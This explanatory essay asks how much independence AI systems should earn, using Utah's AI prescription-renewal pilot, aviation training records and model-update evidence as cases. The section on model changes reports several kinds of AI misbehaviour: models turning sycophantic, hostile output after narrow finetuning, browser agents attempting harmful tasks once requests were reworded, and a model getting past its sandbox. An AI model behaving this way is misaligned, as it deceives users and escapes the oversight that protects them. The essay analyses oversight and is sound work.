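*Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2025 article by Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues, applies entrustment to AI tools used in medical education, such as software that screens medical school applications. Olle ten Cate, who devised EPAs, is a co-author. The article proposes judging a tool by its ability, integrity and benevolence, the qualities in Mayer's model of trust, and then choosing how far to rely on it.

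Suppose a medical school wants AI to rank its applicants. Staff could assess the tool's ability by comparing its rankings of past applications with those of experienced assessors. Integrity here means transparency and honesty. To check a report from the tool that it ignored home addresses, staff can alter only the address on an application and see whether the ranking changes. Benevolence, which Gin and colleagues define as alignment with ethical principles, is harder to assess. Nobody can observe a program's motives, so staff would have to infer benevolence from results, for instance by checking whether the tool marks down applicants who took a year out to care for a relative.

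Humility is not a separate item on the list, although Gin's earlier work singled it out as the distinctive condition for trusting trainees. It might be unnecessary in a tool that only ranks applications, but a tool that treats patients needs it to recognise the cases it should pass to a doctor.

Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, extend the idea to six levels, ordered by how much harm an unreviewed error could do. Level 0 is for work that AI should not currently do, such as deciding grades or admissions without review. They acknowledge that the comparison with trainees is limited, because an AI system doesn't learn from a supervisor's correction or answer for the outcome.

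Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026) propose three levels of authority in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*. At first, the AI only flags problems. It then recommends actions that people review, and finally acts within narrow limits under continued supervision. The AI moves up only as evidence of safe behaviour accumulates.

### A licence to practise

In November 2025 Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues proposed licensing AI as a medical practitioner. A licence would cover a defined scope of practice, so a system licensed to manage high blood pressure could not treat depression. The system would have to pass an examination and complete a period of supervised work. It would be retested later, and a regulator could discipline it.

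The examination is probably the weakest evidence in this proposal. Certification scores predict patients' outcomes for newly trained doctors, but those doctors have also spent years on the wards. Patil and colleagues warn that a model may answer examination questions correctly and still fail when it has to follow local protocols or work with incomplete information. Most of the evidence about a model's judgment would therefore have to come from the supervised period.

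Bressman has since argued in *Health Affairs* that medicine needs common standards for deciding when AI is ready to practise, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Utah is considering licensing as one of four models for long-term regulation, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the state's medical board. Under licensing, the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would handle enforcement. The other models are physician oversight, clinical trials, and monitoring throughout the system's life.

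HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes a newer pilot in Utah. Commenting on the pilot, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, accepts that AI practising alone should meet the high standards set for humans, but doubts that it can.

### What Utah's agreement allows

A 2024 law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend some state rules so that companies can test AI products. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. It runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and either side can end it at any time.

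The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The agreement lists 192 eligible drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the memorandum also identifies kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list.

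A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system then checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions, for a more recent prescription with a different dose. If it finds one, it refers the case to a physician. Otherwise it asks the patient about the condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health, then either recommends renewal or refers the case to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer a renewal back.

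Supervision loosens in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

The agreement requires Doctronic to report measures such as how often its system agrees with physicians, but it sets no pass mark for any of them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that the system must show consistent safety before each move. Officials would have to decide what counts as consistent, and could do so after seeing the results.

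Accounts differ on how much physicians must review in the first phase. A department spokesperson told MedPage Today (2026) that they would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* gives the same figure. The signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients in total and doesn't mention drug classes in this context. That wording should apply unless the office's director has amended it in writing, which the terms allow. The spokesperson's version would be a much more demanding test, because the list of drugs has nine classes and physicians would have to review 2,250 prescriptions.

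Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also differs from the agreement on the second phase. It reports that the company will sample 10 per cent of cases, whereas the agreement calls for a physician to review all of them.

### What 250 clean cases can show

A system that makes no serious errors in 250 cases may still make them occasionally. The rule of three gives a quick estimate of how often. If the true rate of serious error is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives approximately:

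Highest plausible error rate = 3 ÷ *n*

If no serious errors occur in a series of cases, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence range for the error rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases. That limit is 1.2 per cent after 250 error-free cases and 0.24 per cent after 1,250, the total for Utah's first two phases. Showing that serious errors affect fewer than one patient in 10,000 would take about 30,000 error-free cases.

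Even an error-free first phase would therefore not rule out 12 serious errors among the next 1,000 patients, who would get their drugs before a physician looked at the decision. If the system renewed 10,000 prescriptions a month in the third phase with an error rate of 0.24 per cent, it would make about 24 serious errors, and reviewers who sampled 5 to 10 per cent of renewals would come across one or two of them.

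These limits also assume that reviewers notice every serious error and that the cases are independent and typical of later ones. An average can hide a problem with a few drugs. Only five of the 192 listed drugs are in the class that prevents blood clots, where a bad renewal can cause serious bleeding. If requests were spread evenly across the list, six or seven of the first 250 would involve that class. After seven cases without a serious error, the error rate for those drugs could still be as high as 35 per cent. (This figure uses the exact formula, because the rule of three is inaccurate for so few cases.) The spokesperson's version of the first phase would reduce this limit to 1.2 per cent for every class.

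### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28 per cent of cases. Physicians considered 69 per cent of these escalations appropriate and 31 per cent overcautious.

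Doctronic's proposal to the state had earlier cited a much higher figure, from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that this study impressed Utah's officials. The difference between the two figures doesn't mean that the system got worse, because the tasks were different. An urgent-care patient has a new complaint, while a renewal depends on what has changed since the last prescription. The earlier measure of agreement also seems to have been loose. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81 per cent of cases, so if both percentages cover all 500 patients, at least 18 per cent had matching plans despite different diagnoses. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study.

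When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases. This figure is biased in the system's favour, because a second review could turn a disagreement into an agreement, but cases where the first physician agreed did not get one. The state's slides include a fairer comparison, in which reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other.

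The physicians who supplied these data worked with Doctronic, and the published percentages do not come from the independent review that the state has since started. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own analysis rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office concluded that the system's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

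### The medical board's objections and the state's changes

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it began. They also argued that a physician uses each renewal to check doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, so renewals are not routine paperwork. The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was still approving every renewal. That answers the concern about patients in the pilot's first phase, but not the objection to its later phases.

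Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, had raised further problems in March. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises her concern that patients would miss check-ups, because doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to see them. She also criticised Doctronic's terms of service, which disclaimed liability, and the lack of a plan for independent evaluation.

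The state's memorandum of 6 May accepted several of these criticisms. It proposed deleting a clause stating that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and lifting a cap on damages that could be as low as $200. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and adding set questions about bleeding before any renewal of three drugs that prevent clots. A patient who answered yes to any question would go to a physician.

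The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full medical records or have a free video appointment, and record the reason if they declined. It did not require access to the records. A requirement would have shut out many patients without a regular doctor, about 22 per cent of Utah adults by one estimate. The office also noted that pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew prescriptions without full records. But it conceded that missing information matters most in long-term illness, and that a pharmacist or emergency doctor at least meets the patient.

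It is also unclear who is accountable for a prescription renewal. The renewal can carry the name of a prescriber who has had no contact with the patient, and the agreement protects that prescriber from disciplinary action for relying on the AI. An engineer who sealed drawings on similar terms would not be in responsible charge of them.

The pilot was still in its first phase in August. In October a physician still had to approve every renewal the AI recommended, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). HealthDay reported in November that the state had kept the programme but dropped two drugs. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

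Utah has approved three more clinical pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that one company, August AI, will also renew prescriptions and that its system screens patients for suicidal thoughts. Another, Nolla Health, can start treatment for acne with any of eight creams and gels. Physicians check prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients in advance, review those for the next 400 weekly, and then sample at least 10 per cent each month. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent after 100 cases without an error. That is easier to accept for a cream that may irritate the skin than for a drug that can cause bleeding. Nolla also met the medical board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

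### Whether agreement with a physician tests judgment

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the board in June that agreement rates alone do not show that the AI is safe to work independently. It wanted evidence on whether the AI misses clinically important problems. The table gives a rough estimate based on the five-month results, scaled to 1,000 requests. It uses the first physician's opinion and assumes that a physician who called an escalation overcautious would have renewed the prescription.

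| AI's decision | Physician would renew | Physician wanted more information |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| Escalated | 87 | 193 |

The AI and the physician agreed on 848 requests, or 85 per cent. A program that approved everything would have agreed with the physician on 742, or 74 per cent. Most of the agreement therefore arises because most renewals are appropriate. The right-hand column is a better measure of the AI's judgment. Physicians wanted more information in 258 cases, and the AI escalated 193 of them, about 75 per cent. If the second physicians were right whenever they overruled the first, the figure rises to about 90 per cent. The AI therefore escalates most of the cases that physicians would stop, but misses between about a tenth and a quarter of them.

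Even these figures depend on what the reviewers could see, because they judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. A patient with failing kidneys may feel well and answer every question truthfully, and a record of dispensed drugs will not include her latest blood test. If the reviewer doesn't think to ask for it either, the AI and the physician will agree on a harmful renewal, which will count as a success in the pilot. Reviewers who see the AI's recommendation first may also defer to it, a tendency called automation bias. The state could reduce both problems by having physicians decide before they see the AI's recommendation and by giving some of them the full medical record.

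Testers could measure judgment more directly with invented patients. The set questions about bleeding make a poor test because the AI only has to follow the rule, so a better test would involve a danger that no rule mentions. For example, a woman renewing her blood pressure tablets might mention that her husband now sorts her pills because she keeps forgetting whether she has taken them. The AI should escalate that request, but it should renew the same prescription for a woman whose husband just collects it from the pharmacy. If it escalated all of 250 varied cases of the first kind and still renewed the harmless ones, the upper limit on its miss rate for similar cases would be about 1.2 per cent by the rule of three.

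## Whether a track record survives a change of model, copy or scaffold

A run of 250 sound prescription renewals is evidence about the system that handled them. If Doctronic replaced the model behind its system or rewrote its instructions, some of that evidence might no longer apply. This problem seldom arises in a residency programme, because the resident who closed wounds last year is the same person who will close them this year. An operator of AI agents must decide how much of a record still counts after a change of model version or scaffold, and how much evidence a thousand copies of one agent supply.

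### Why a pilot's record follows the pilot

People's abilities and habits usually change slowly. A first officer who panics at surprises in one airline's simulator will probably do so in the next airline's. The first airline's records are therefore useful to the second, but only if they describe what happened and the second airline reads them. When Atlas Air, a US cargo airline, hired a first officer in July 2017, it learned only part of his history.

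On 23 February 2019 he was flying a Boeing 767 towards Houston with cargo for Amazon. In light turbulence, his wrist or watch probably touched the switch for go-around mode, which pilots use to abandon a landing. Thrust increased and the nose began to rise. According to the NTSB's *Rapid Descent and Crash into Water* (2020), he probably mistook the acceleration for a steep climb, and he pushed the aircraft into a dive. The captain reacted late and never clearly took control. The aircraft hit a marsh 32 seconds after the mode change, killing both pilots and a third riding in the cockpit.

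The first officer had struggled at four earlier airlines:

| Employer | Training record | What he told Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| CommutAir, 2011 | Did not finish initial training | Left the job out |
| Air Wisconsin, 2012 | Did not finish initial training | Left the job out |
| Trans States, 2014 | Failed an oral examination and a flight test, then passed both; unsatisfactory line check | Listed the job |
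| Mesa, 2015–17 | Tried to become a captain and failed | Listed the job but not the failure |

At the time, US airlines had to request records from each of an applicant's employers over the previous five years. The pilot had worked for Air Wisconsin in that period, but Atlas did not know this and so did not request its records. Mesa sent a record that described his failed promotion as "returning to FO" (first officer). Neither Atlas's personnel staff nor the contractor who reviewed the file recognised this as a warning, and the pilot was already training in the 767 simulator when the records arrived.

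The missing history was largely about the first officer's judgment. A Mesa check pilot recalled that he explained things well in the briefing room and performed some expected tasks well, but became flustered when anything unexpected happened and pushed buttons without thinking. Atlas's examiner saw similar behaviour in September 2017 and failed him. He passed four days later, after remedial training. The manager who reviewed his difficulties blamed interrupted training, family problems and nerves, an explanation that was easier to believe without knowing about the earlier failures. The NTSB could not establish whether the full history would have changed Atlas's decisions.

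In 2010, after the Colgan Air crash, Congress ordered the FAA to build an electronic database of pilots' records. The FAA missed a later deadline of April 2017, about two months before Atlas hired the first officer. The NTSB listed the delay among the contributing causes of the Atlas crash.

The FAA's *Pilot Records Database* (2021) requires airlines to upload records of training, checks, disciplinary action and departures, typically within 30 days, and to consult the database before a new pilot starts flying for them. The database also holds FAA records of failed flight tests. Entries stay until the pilot dies or 99 years have passed since the pilot's birth. An airline can see them only with the pilot's consent, and pilots can challenge mistakes. Airlines may not upload records about events reported through voluntary safety programmes, so people who admit errors keep their protection. The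 old system of requesting records ended in September 2024.

The pilot records database stores selected facts rather than whole training files, so a hiring airline still has to ask what an ambiguous entry means. But the airline can no longer miss a past employer just because the applicant left it off a form. The NTSB had pressed for a database that airlines could search by a pilot's certificate number. AI agents have no such number, and a product can keep its name while the developer changes the underlying model. An operator's log therefore needs to record the model version, instructions, tools and memory used for each task.

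### From one aircraft variant to the next

Airlines also must decide how much of a pilot's experience still counts when the aircraft changes. The FAA compares a new variant with one the pilot already flies and gives each difference two grades from A to E, one for training and one for checking. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025) describes the levels.

| Level | Kind of difference | Minimum training | Check afterwards |
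|---|---|---|---|
| A | Minor or obvious to the pilot | Reading a bulletin or revised manual page | None at the time |
| B | A system or procedure that needs explanation | A lecture or computer lesson | The task or system concerned |
| C | A system that needs hands-on practice | A device that reproduces the system | Selected manoeuvres or systems, on a suitable device |
| D | Tasks that combine several skills in flight | A device that responds in real time | Partial proficiency check |
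| E | Tasks that need highly realistic practice | A full flight simulator | Normally a full proficiency check |

The largest difference between the two aircraft sets the minimum training requirement, whereas an average would let fifty trivial differences dilute a serious one. A pilot moving from the old variant to the new one may also need more training than a pilot moving the other way.

Aircraft names are a poor guide to how much of a pilot's experience carries over from one aircraft to another. The FAA (2007) found that the Airbus A320, A330 and A340 handled so similarly that recent flying on one could count towards another. By contrast, it gave the different displays and switch positions in two versions of the Boeing 767 as an example of a Level D difference.

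The system failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA set the training for pilots of the previous generation at Level B, so they could qualify with a computer course. AVweb's *FAA To Require Sim Training on 737 MAX* recounts that Boeing had insisted these pilots needed no extra simulator sessions. But the MAX had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. The course did not mention MCAS. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

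In 2016, FAA evaluators compared how the two generations of the 737 handled and judged the course suitable. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* (2020) notes that they repeated the comparison in March 2019, with revised software, and confirmed the earlier result. Two aircraft can feel alike in normal flight and still behave very differently after a sensor fails. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, so the FAA group responsible for the training level did not fully know the difference it was evaluating.

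An early draft of the FAA's revised MAX training covered MCAS but required no simulator sessions, according to Aviation Week's *No simulator sessions needed for revised MAX training, FAA says*. After a joint evaluation with regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe, the FAA (2020) required ground training and sessions in a full flight simulator before pilots flew the MAX. Pilots now practise responding to a tail control that moves by itself, to false readings from the sensor, and to one fault that sets off several alarms. They must repeat some of these exercises at least every three years.

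### What a new model version keeps

Boeing's engineers knew they had added MCAS and could have told everyone who needed to know. An AI developer often cannot list what has changed between two versions of a model, because training adjusts the model's weights without producing a description of the new behaviour. The developer has to test for the differences, and will find only those the tests cover.

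In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version did well in the company's standard tests, and users in a trial seemed to prefer it. It also flattered people more than the previous version had, and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company explained that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but that none of the tests it used to decide on the release measured flattery.

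A new version may also answer more questions correctly but be less cautious. In a test of questions about people, reported in OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (April 2025), o3 answered 59 per cent correctly, compared with 47 per cent for the older o1, but it invented answers 33 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for o1. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, both true and false. An operator who trusted o1 partly because it tended to decline rather than guess would have lost some of that caution by upgrading.

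Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a set of questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original gave none. The researchers chose unusually bad training data, so the result does not show how often ordinary updates do this. Still, an operator cannot assume that an update changes a model's behaviour only in the area the developer intended.

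More capability can also make an old record misleading. OpenAI's long-running model got past its sandbox. Earlier models had clean records on that restriction, but perhaps because they lacked the ability or persistence to break it rather than because they showed restraint.

An operator can look for such changes by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. Suppose the old version completed 900 of 1,000 tasks correctly and the new one completes 930, having fixed 60 old failures and introduced 30 new ones. If all 30 are refunds sent to the wrong customer, the operator should withdraw permission for refunds, even though the overall success rate has risen by 3 percentage points. This follows the FAA's rule that the largest difference sets the requirement.

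### The same model in a different scaffold

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI tests, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for all developers' models, and 99.9 per cent on a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. The model was the same, so the difference came from the software around it.

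The comparison measures skill at puzzles and does not directly measure safety. But an agent that fails at a harmful action in one scaffold may succeed in another with better memory, so a record of harmless failures can stop being reassuring as soon as an operator upgrades the scaffold.

Models can also become less cautious when they gain tools. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (2024), Kumar, Lau and colleagues gave models 100 harmful tasks, in a chat and then with control of a web browser. Models that refused requests in the chat often attempted the same tasks in the browser. When people reworded the requests to get round refusals, the agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100. Developers have since trained newer models on agents' work, so these figures don't show current refusal rates. Still, a record of sensible refusals in conversation is weak evidence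 of how a model will behave with tools.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that the effect of a scaffold depends on both the scaffold and the model. It compared six models' answers on safety tests with and without three kinds of scaffold. Two of the scaffolds made little practical difference. The third, which splits a problem into parts and then combines the answers, produced roughly one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Part of that increase arose because splitting the questions removed their multiple-choice options, so the measurement changed along with the models' behaviour. The same scaffold also made some models safer and others less safe, so an operator cannot apply one correction for a scaffold to every model.

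A change in how the provider runs a model can matter too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes faults in its serving systems that made Claude's answers worse for several weeks. One fault affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. Customers who logged the model's name and their own scaffold would have seen no change in either. To catch this kind of fault, an operator can run a small, fixed set of tests every day and compare the results with earlier ones.

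### How much evidence copies add

Fifty residents who each perform 200 procedures provide evidence about 50 people, whereas 50 copies of an agent that each complete 200 tasks provide evidence about only one set of weights. The copies may give different answers because a model's output is partly random, but they share the flaws of those weights.

For *τ-bench* (2024), Yao, Shinn and colleagues had agents serve simulated customers and repeated each task several times. An agent using GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of the shop tasks on a single attempt. It completed nearly a quarter of them eight times in a row, compared with the 2 per cent or so expected if every attempt had been an independent draw. The agent reliably succeeded at some tasks and repeatedly failed at others, so a second attempt at the same task added much less information than a first attempt at a new one.

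Different models share errors as well. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four options, random errors would match a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from operating a database, but the finding is a reason not to treat a second model as an independent reviewer.

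Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 2 per cent of tasks. If a checker with unrelated weaknesses misses 10 per cent of those mistakes, 0.2 per cent of tasks go wrong unnoticed. If the checker shares the agent's weaknesses and misses 60 per cent, 1.2 per cent do, six times as many.

Statisticians allow for this kind of similarity by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent tasks that would provide as much information as the actual ones. If an agent has done the same number of tasks of each kind:

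Effective sample = total tasks ÷ [1 + (tasks per kind − 1) × within-kind correlation]

The within-kind correlation is 0 if tasks of the same kind are no more alike in outcome than tasks of different kinds, and 1 if all tasks of the same kind have the same outcome. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks without a serious error, 100 each of 100 kinds, and the correlation is 0.2. Dividing 10,000 by 1 + 99 × 0.2, or 20.8, gives an effective sample size of about 480.

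By the rule of three, 10,000 independent tasks without a serious error would put the highest plausible error rate at 0.03 per cent. With an effective sample of 480, the limit is about 0.6 per cent, so the operator should allow for as many as 60 serious errors in the next 10,000 tasks instead of 3.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, but not an unreasonably high one. A correlation of roughly 0.4 would produce a pattern like the one in *τ-bench*, though that test repeated identical tasks, whose outcomes should be more correlated than those of tasks of the same general kind. An operator can estimate the correlation from its own logs if they contain enough failures, but an operator with no failures has to use an estimate from tests or from less serious errors.

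More tasks of the same kinds add little evidence. If the agent completed a million tasks of the same 100 kinds, the effective sample would rise only to about 500. Spreading the original 10,000 tasks over 1,000 kinds would raise it to about 3,600 and lower the error limit to 0.08 per cent. Copies are useful when an operator gives them different kinds of work, but a large fleet doing the same job mostly repeats the same evidence.

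### Counting an old record at a discount

After an update, an operator could discard the old version's record completely or count all of it. Medical statisticians face a similar choice when they want to use patients from an earlier trial, and one method they use is to count each earlier patient as a fraction of a new one. For agents with no serious errors under either version, the calculation is simple:

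Counted sample = weight × old effective sample + new effective sample

The weight given to the old record ranges from 0, if that record is irrelevant, to 1, if the update changed nothing that matters. Suppose the old version has an effective sample of 480 and the new version has 200, with no serious errors in either.

| Weight given to the old record | Counted sample | Highest plausible error rate |
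|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 0.25 | 320 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 440 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 680 | 0.4% |

If the operator requires a limit of 1 per cent before the agent may act alone, it needs a counted sample of 300, which it would reach by giving the old record a weight of about 0.21. People can then debate whether a fifth of the old record is still good evidence, which is easier to examine and dispute than a general feeling that the two versions are similar.

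No formula gives the right weight for an inherited record, but paired tests offer some guidance. If the old and new versions behave alike on hundreds of varied tasks, including staged hazards, the operator can justify a higher weight. The operator should set a separate weight for each kind of work. An agent that still matches invoices the same way but now asks fewer questions about suspicious payments might keep half its record for matching and none for payments. One serious error by the new version outweighs a long inherited record, because it is direct evidence that something has changed.

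The weight should be fixed before anyone sees whether the agent clears the limit. Otherwise, a manager who wants the agent back at work quickly can choose a weight, such as 0.21, that lets it pass.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

The FDA can settle such questions in advance for medical devices that contain AI. Normally, a manufacturer needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, the manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes in it without another submission. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for the plan to include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

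Suppose a company sells software that detects irregular heartbeats, and plans to retrain it each year on recordings from new hospitals. Its plan might require the retrained software to find at least 95 per cent of irregular rhythms in recordings not used in training, both overall and in patients over 80. If a new version finds 97 per cent overall but only 91 per cent in the older patients, the company cannot release it under the plan. If the company also wants the software to diagnose heart attacks, it needs a new submission, because that would change the device's purpose.

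An operator could write a similar plan for updates to an agent's model. A new version might keep the old one's permission to match invoices if it did at least as well on 500 past invoices and stopped correctly at all 60 staged problems. Permission to pay suppliers might lapse at every update and return only after the new version had worked under supervision. Terms like these would have made Utah's agreement with Doctronic clearer, since it set no pass marks for its measures.

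Such plans suit foreseeable changes, such as a yearly retraining on more heartbeat recordings, which is narrow and has a known purpose. Replacing a general-purpose model can alter behaviour that nobody thought to list, as OpenAI discovered when an update made its model more flattering. The manufacturer also runs the tests, so the plan depends on honest reporting, which regulators did not get from Boeing's technical pilots.

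### When the evidence stops applying

A plan for updates does not help if an agent stays the same and its surroundings change. Shajari, an independent researcher in Canada, addressed both kinds of change in a November 2026 proposal. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* treats an agent's authority as a conclusion that software must work out again whenever the evidence for it stops applying.

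The proposal separates evidence that is valid from evidence that is applicable. A test of a trading agent in calm markets remains valid during a crash, because the test was genuine and its results were correct. It no longer applies, because the agent now faces conditions that the test did not cover. Evidence counts only while it is both:

Evidence counts now = valid now AND applicable to present conditions

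The system keeps a map of which evidence supports which claims about the agent. When something relevant changes, it rechecks the affected evidence and withdraws any claim that has lost its support. It then applies the organisation's policy to decide what the agent may still do. In the market crash, an agent that had been trading alone might be limited to smaller trades, to trades that a person must approve, or to recommendations. The agent can regain authority when new evidence supports doing so, but never beyond a ceiling that the responsible person or organisation has set.

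Each change to the agent's authority gets a new number, so that the agent can't use an approval granted before the change. Suppose the agent receives permission for a large order under number 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then leads to a lower trading limit, and the number becomes 42. When the order's turn comes, the software rejects it because it carries the old number. The agent would have to request permission again under the lower limit.

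Shajari applies the same logic to a new model, tool or set of instructions, and to agents that rewrite their own memory or skills while they work. The changed agent does not keep its permissions just because it has the same name and passwords. If an agent updates its memory every few minutes, someone would have to define which updates matter, or the system would keep rechecking harmless notes.

The rule is also stricter than discounting evidence, because each piece must count in full or not at all, even a record that is probably half relevant. An organisation could soften this in its policy, for example by allowing small payments based on older evidence but large ones only on evidence from the current version.

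Shajari tested the design only in simulated trading. In scripted scenarios, the software denied unauthorised actions, reduced and restored the agent's authority as the evidence changed, ignored irrelevant changes, and rejected out-of-date orders before they reached a simulated broker. These tests check that the program follows its own rules, but they do not measure whether an agent under those rules causes less harm, or whether the method would work in a hospital or a payroll office.

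The method also depends on people to record the assumptions behind each piece of evidence, and on software to detect when one fails. A crash in share prices is easy to detect, but a fault in a provider's servers or a new tendency to flatter customers may go undetected until someone tests for it.

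## Pressure to trust too early

The organisation that decides how much evidence is enough for more independence usually also needs the work done. A hospital with gaps in its night rota, an airline with more flights than captains and a software company with a backlog all gain as soon as they loosen supervision. Any harm is likely to be rare, to come later and to affect someone else.

### Why the gain comes before the harm

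Suppose an agent updates 100 customer accounts a day, and a person spends five minutes approving each update. A manager who removes the approval step frees about eight hours of staff time on the first day. Suppose also that the agent makes one serious error in every 10,000 updates, which the approver would have caught, and that each such error costs $100,000. At $40 an hour, removing approval from 10,000 updates saves only about $33,000, so the decision loses money. But the agent has about an 82 per cent chance of getting through the first 20 working days without a serious error, so the manager will probably look right for at least a month.

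People then treat a month without problems as a reason to loosen supervision further. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a similar process the "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. Hot gas had damaged seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, but the shuttles returned safely, and engineers and managers came to accept the damage. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, advised against flying in the cold. NASA, the company's customer, challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. A seal failed and all seven crew members died.

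### Short staffing and the Leng Review

Supervisors sometimes hand a task to a trainee because nobody else is free. Staff shortages can also change who does a whole job, as happened with physician associates in England's National Health Service (NHS). Physician associates typically train for two years after a first degree, and they assess and treat patients under a doctor's supervision. Anaesthesia associates have a similar role in operating theatres. The NHS introduced both in the early 2000s, partly to free doctors for complex cases, and in 2023 it planned for about 10,000 physician associates by 2036–37.

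Doctors increasingly objected, and in 2024 the government asked Gillian Leng, a former head of the body that writes England's clinical guidelines, to investigate. *The Leng review* (2025) concluded that employers had sometimes used physician associates to fill gaps in doctors' posts without allowing for their shorter training. It also concluded that employers had not always made sure that supervisors had the time and skills to supervise them.

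The evidence on safety was limited and mostly of low quality. Research in general practice did not show convincingly that physician associates were either safe or unsafe. The hospital studies were small, and most compared physician associates with doctors in their second year after medical school. Coroners had named more physician associates than expected in reports on preventing future deaths, but fewer than expected had been involved in "never events", which are serious mistakes that hospitals should always be able to prevent.

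Few of the studies accounted for how closely doctors supervised the associates. Doctors told Leng that supervisors regularly caught potential safety incidents in time. If so, good results may partly reflect the supervisors' work, and an employer cannot use them as evidence that associates need less supervision.

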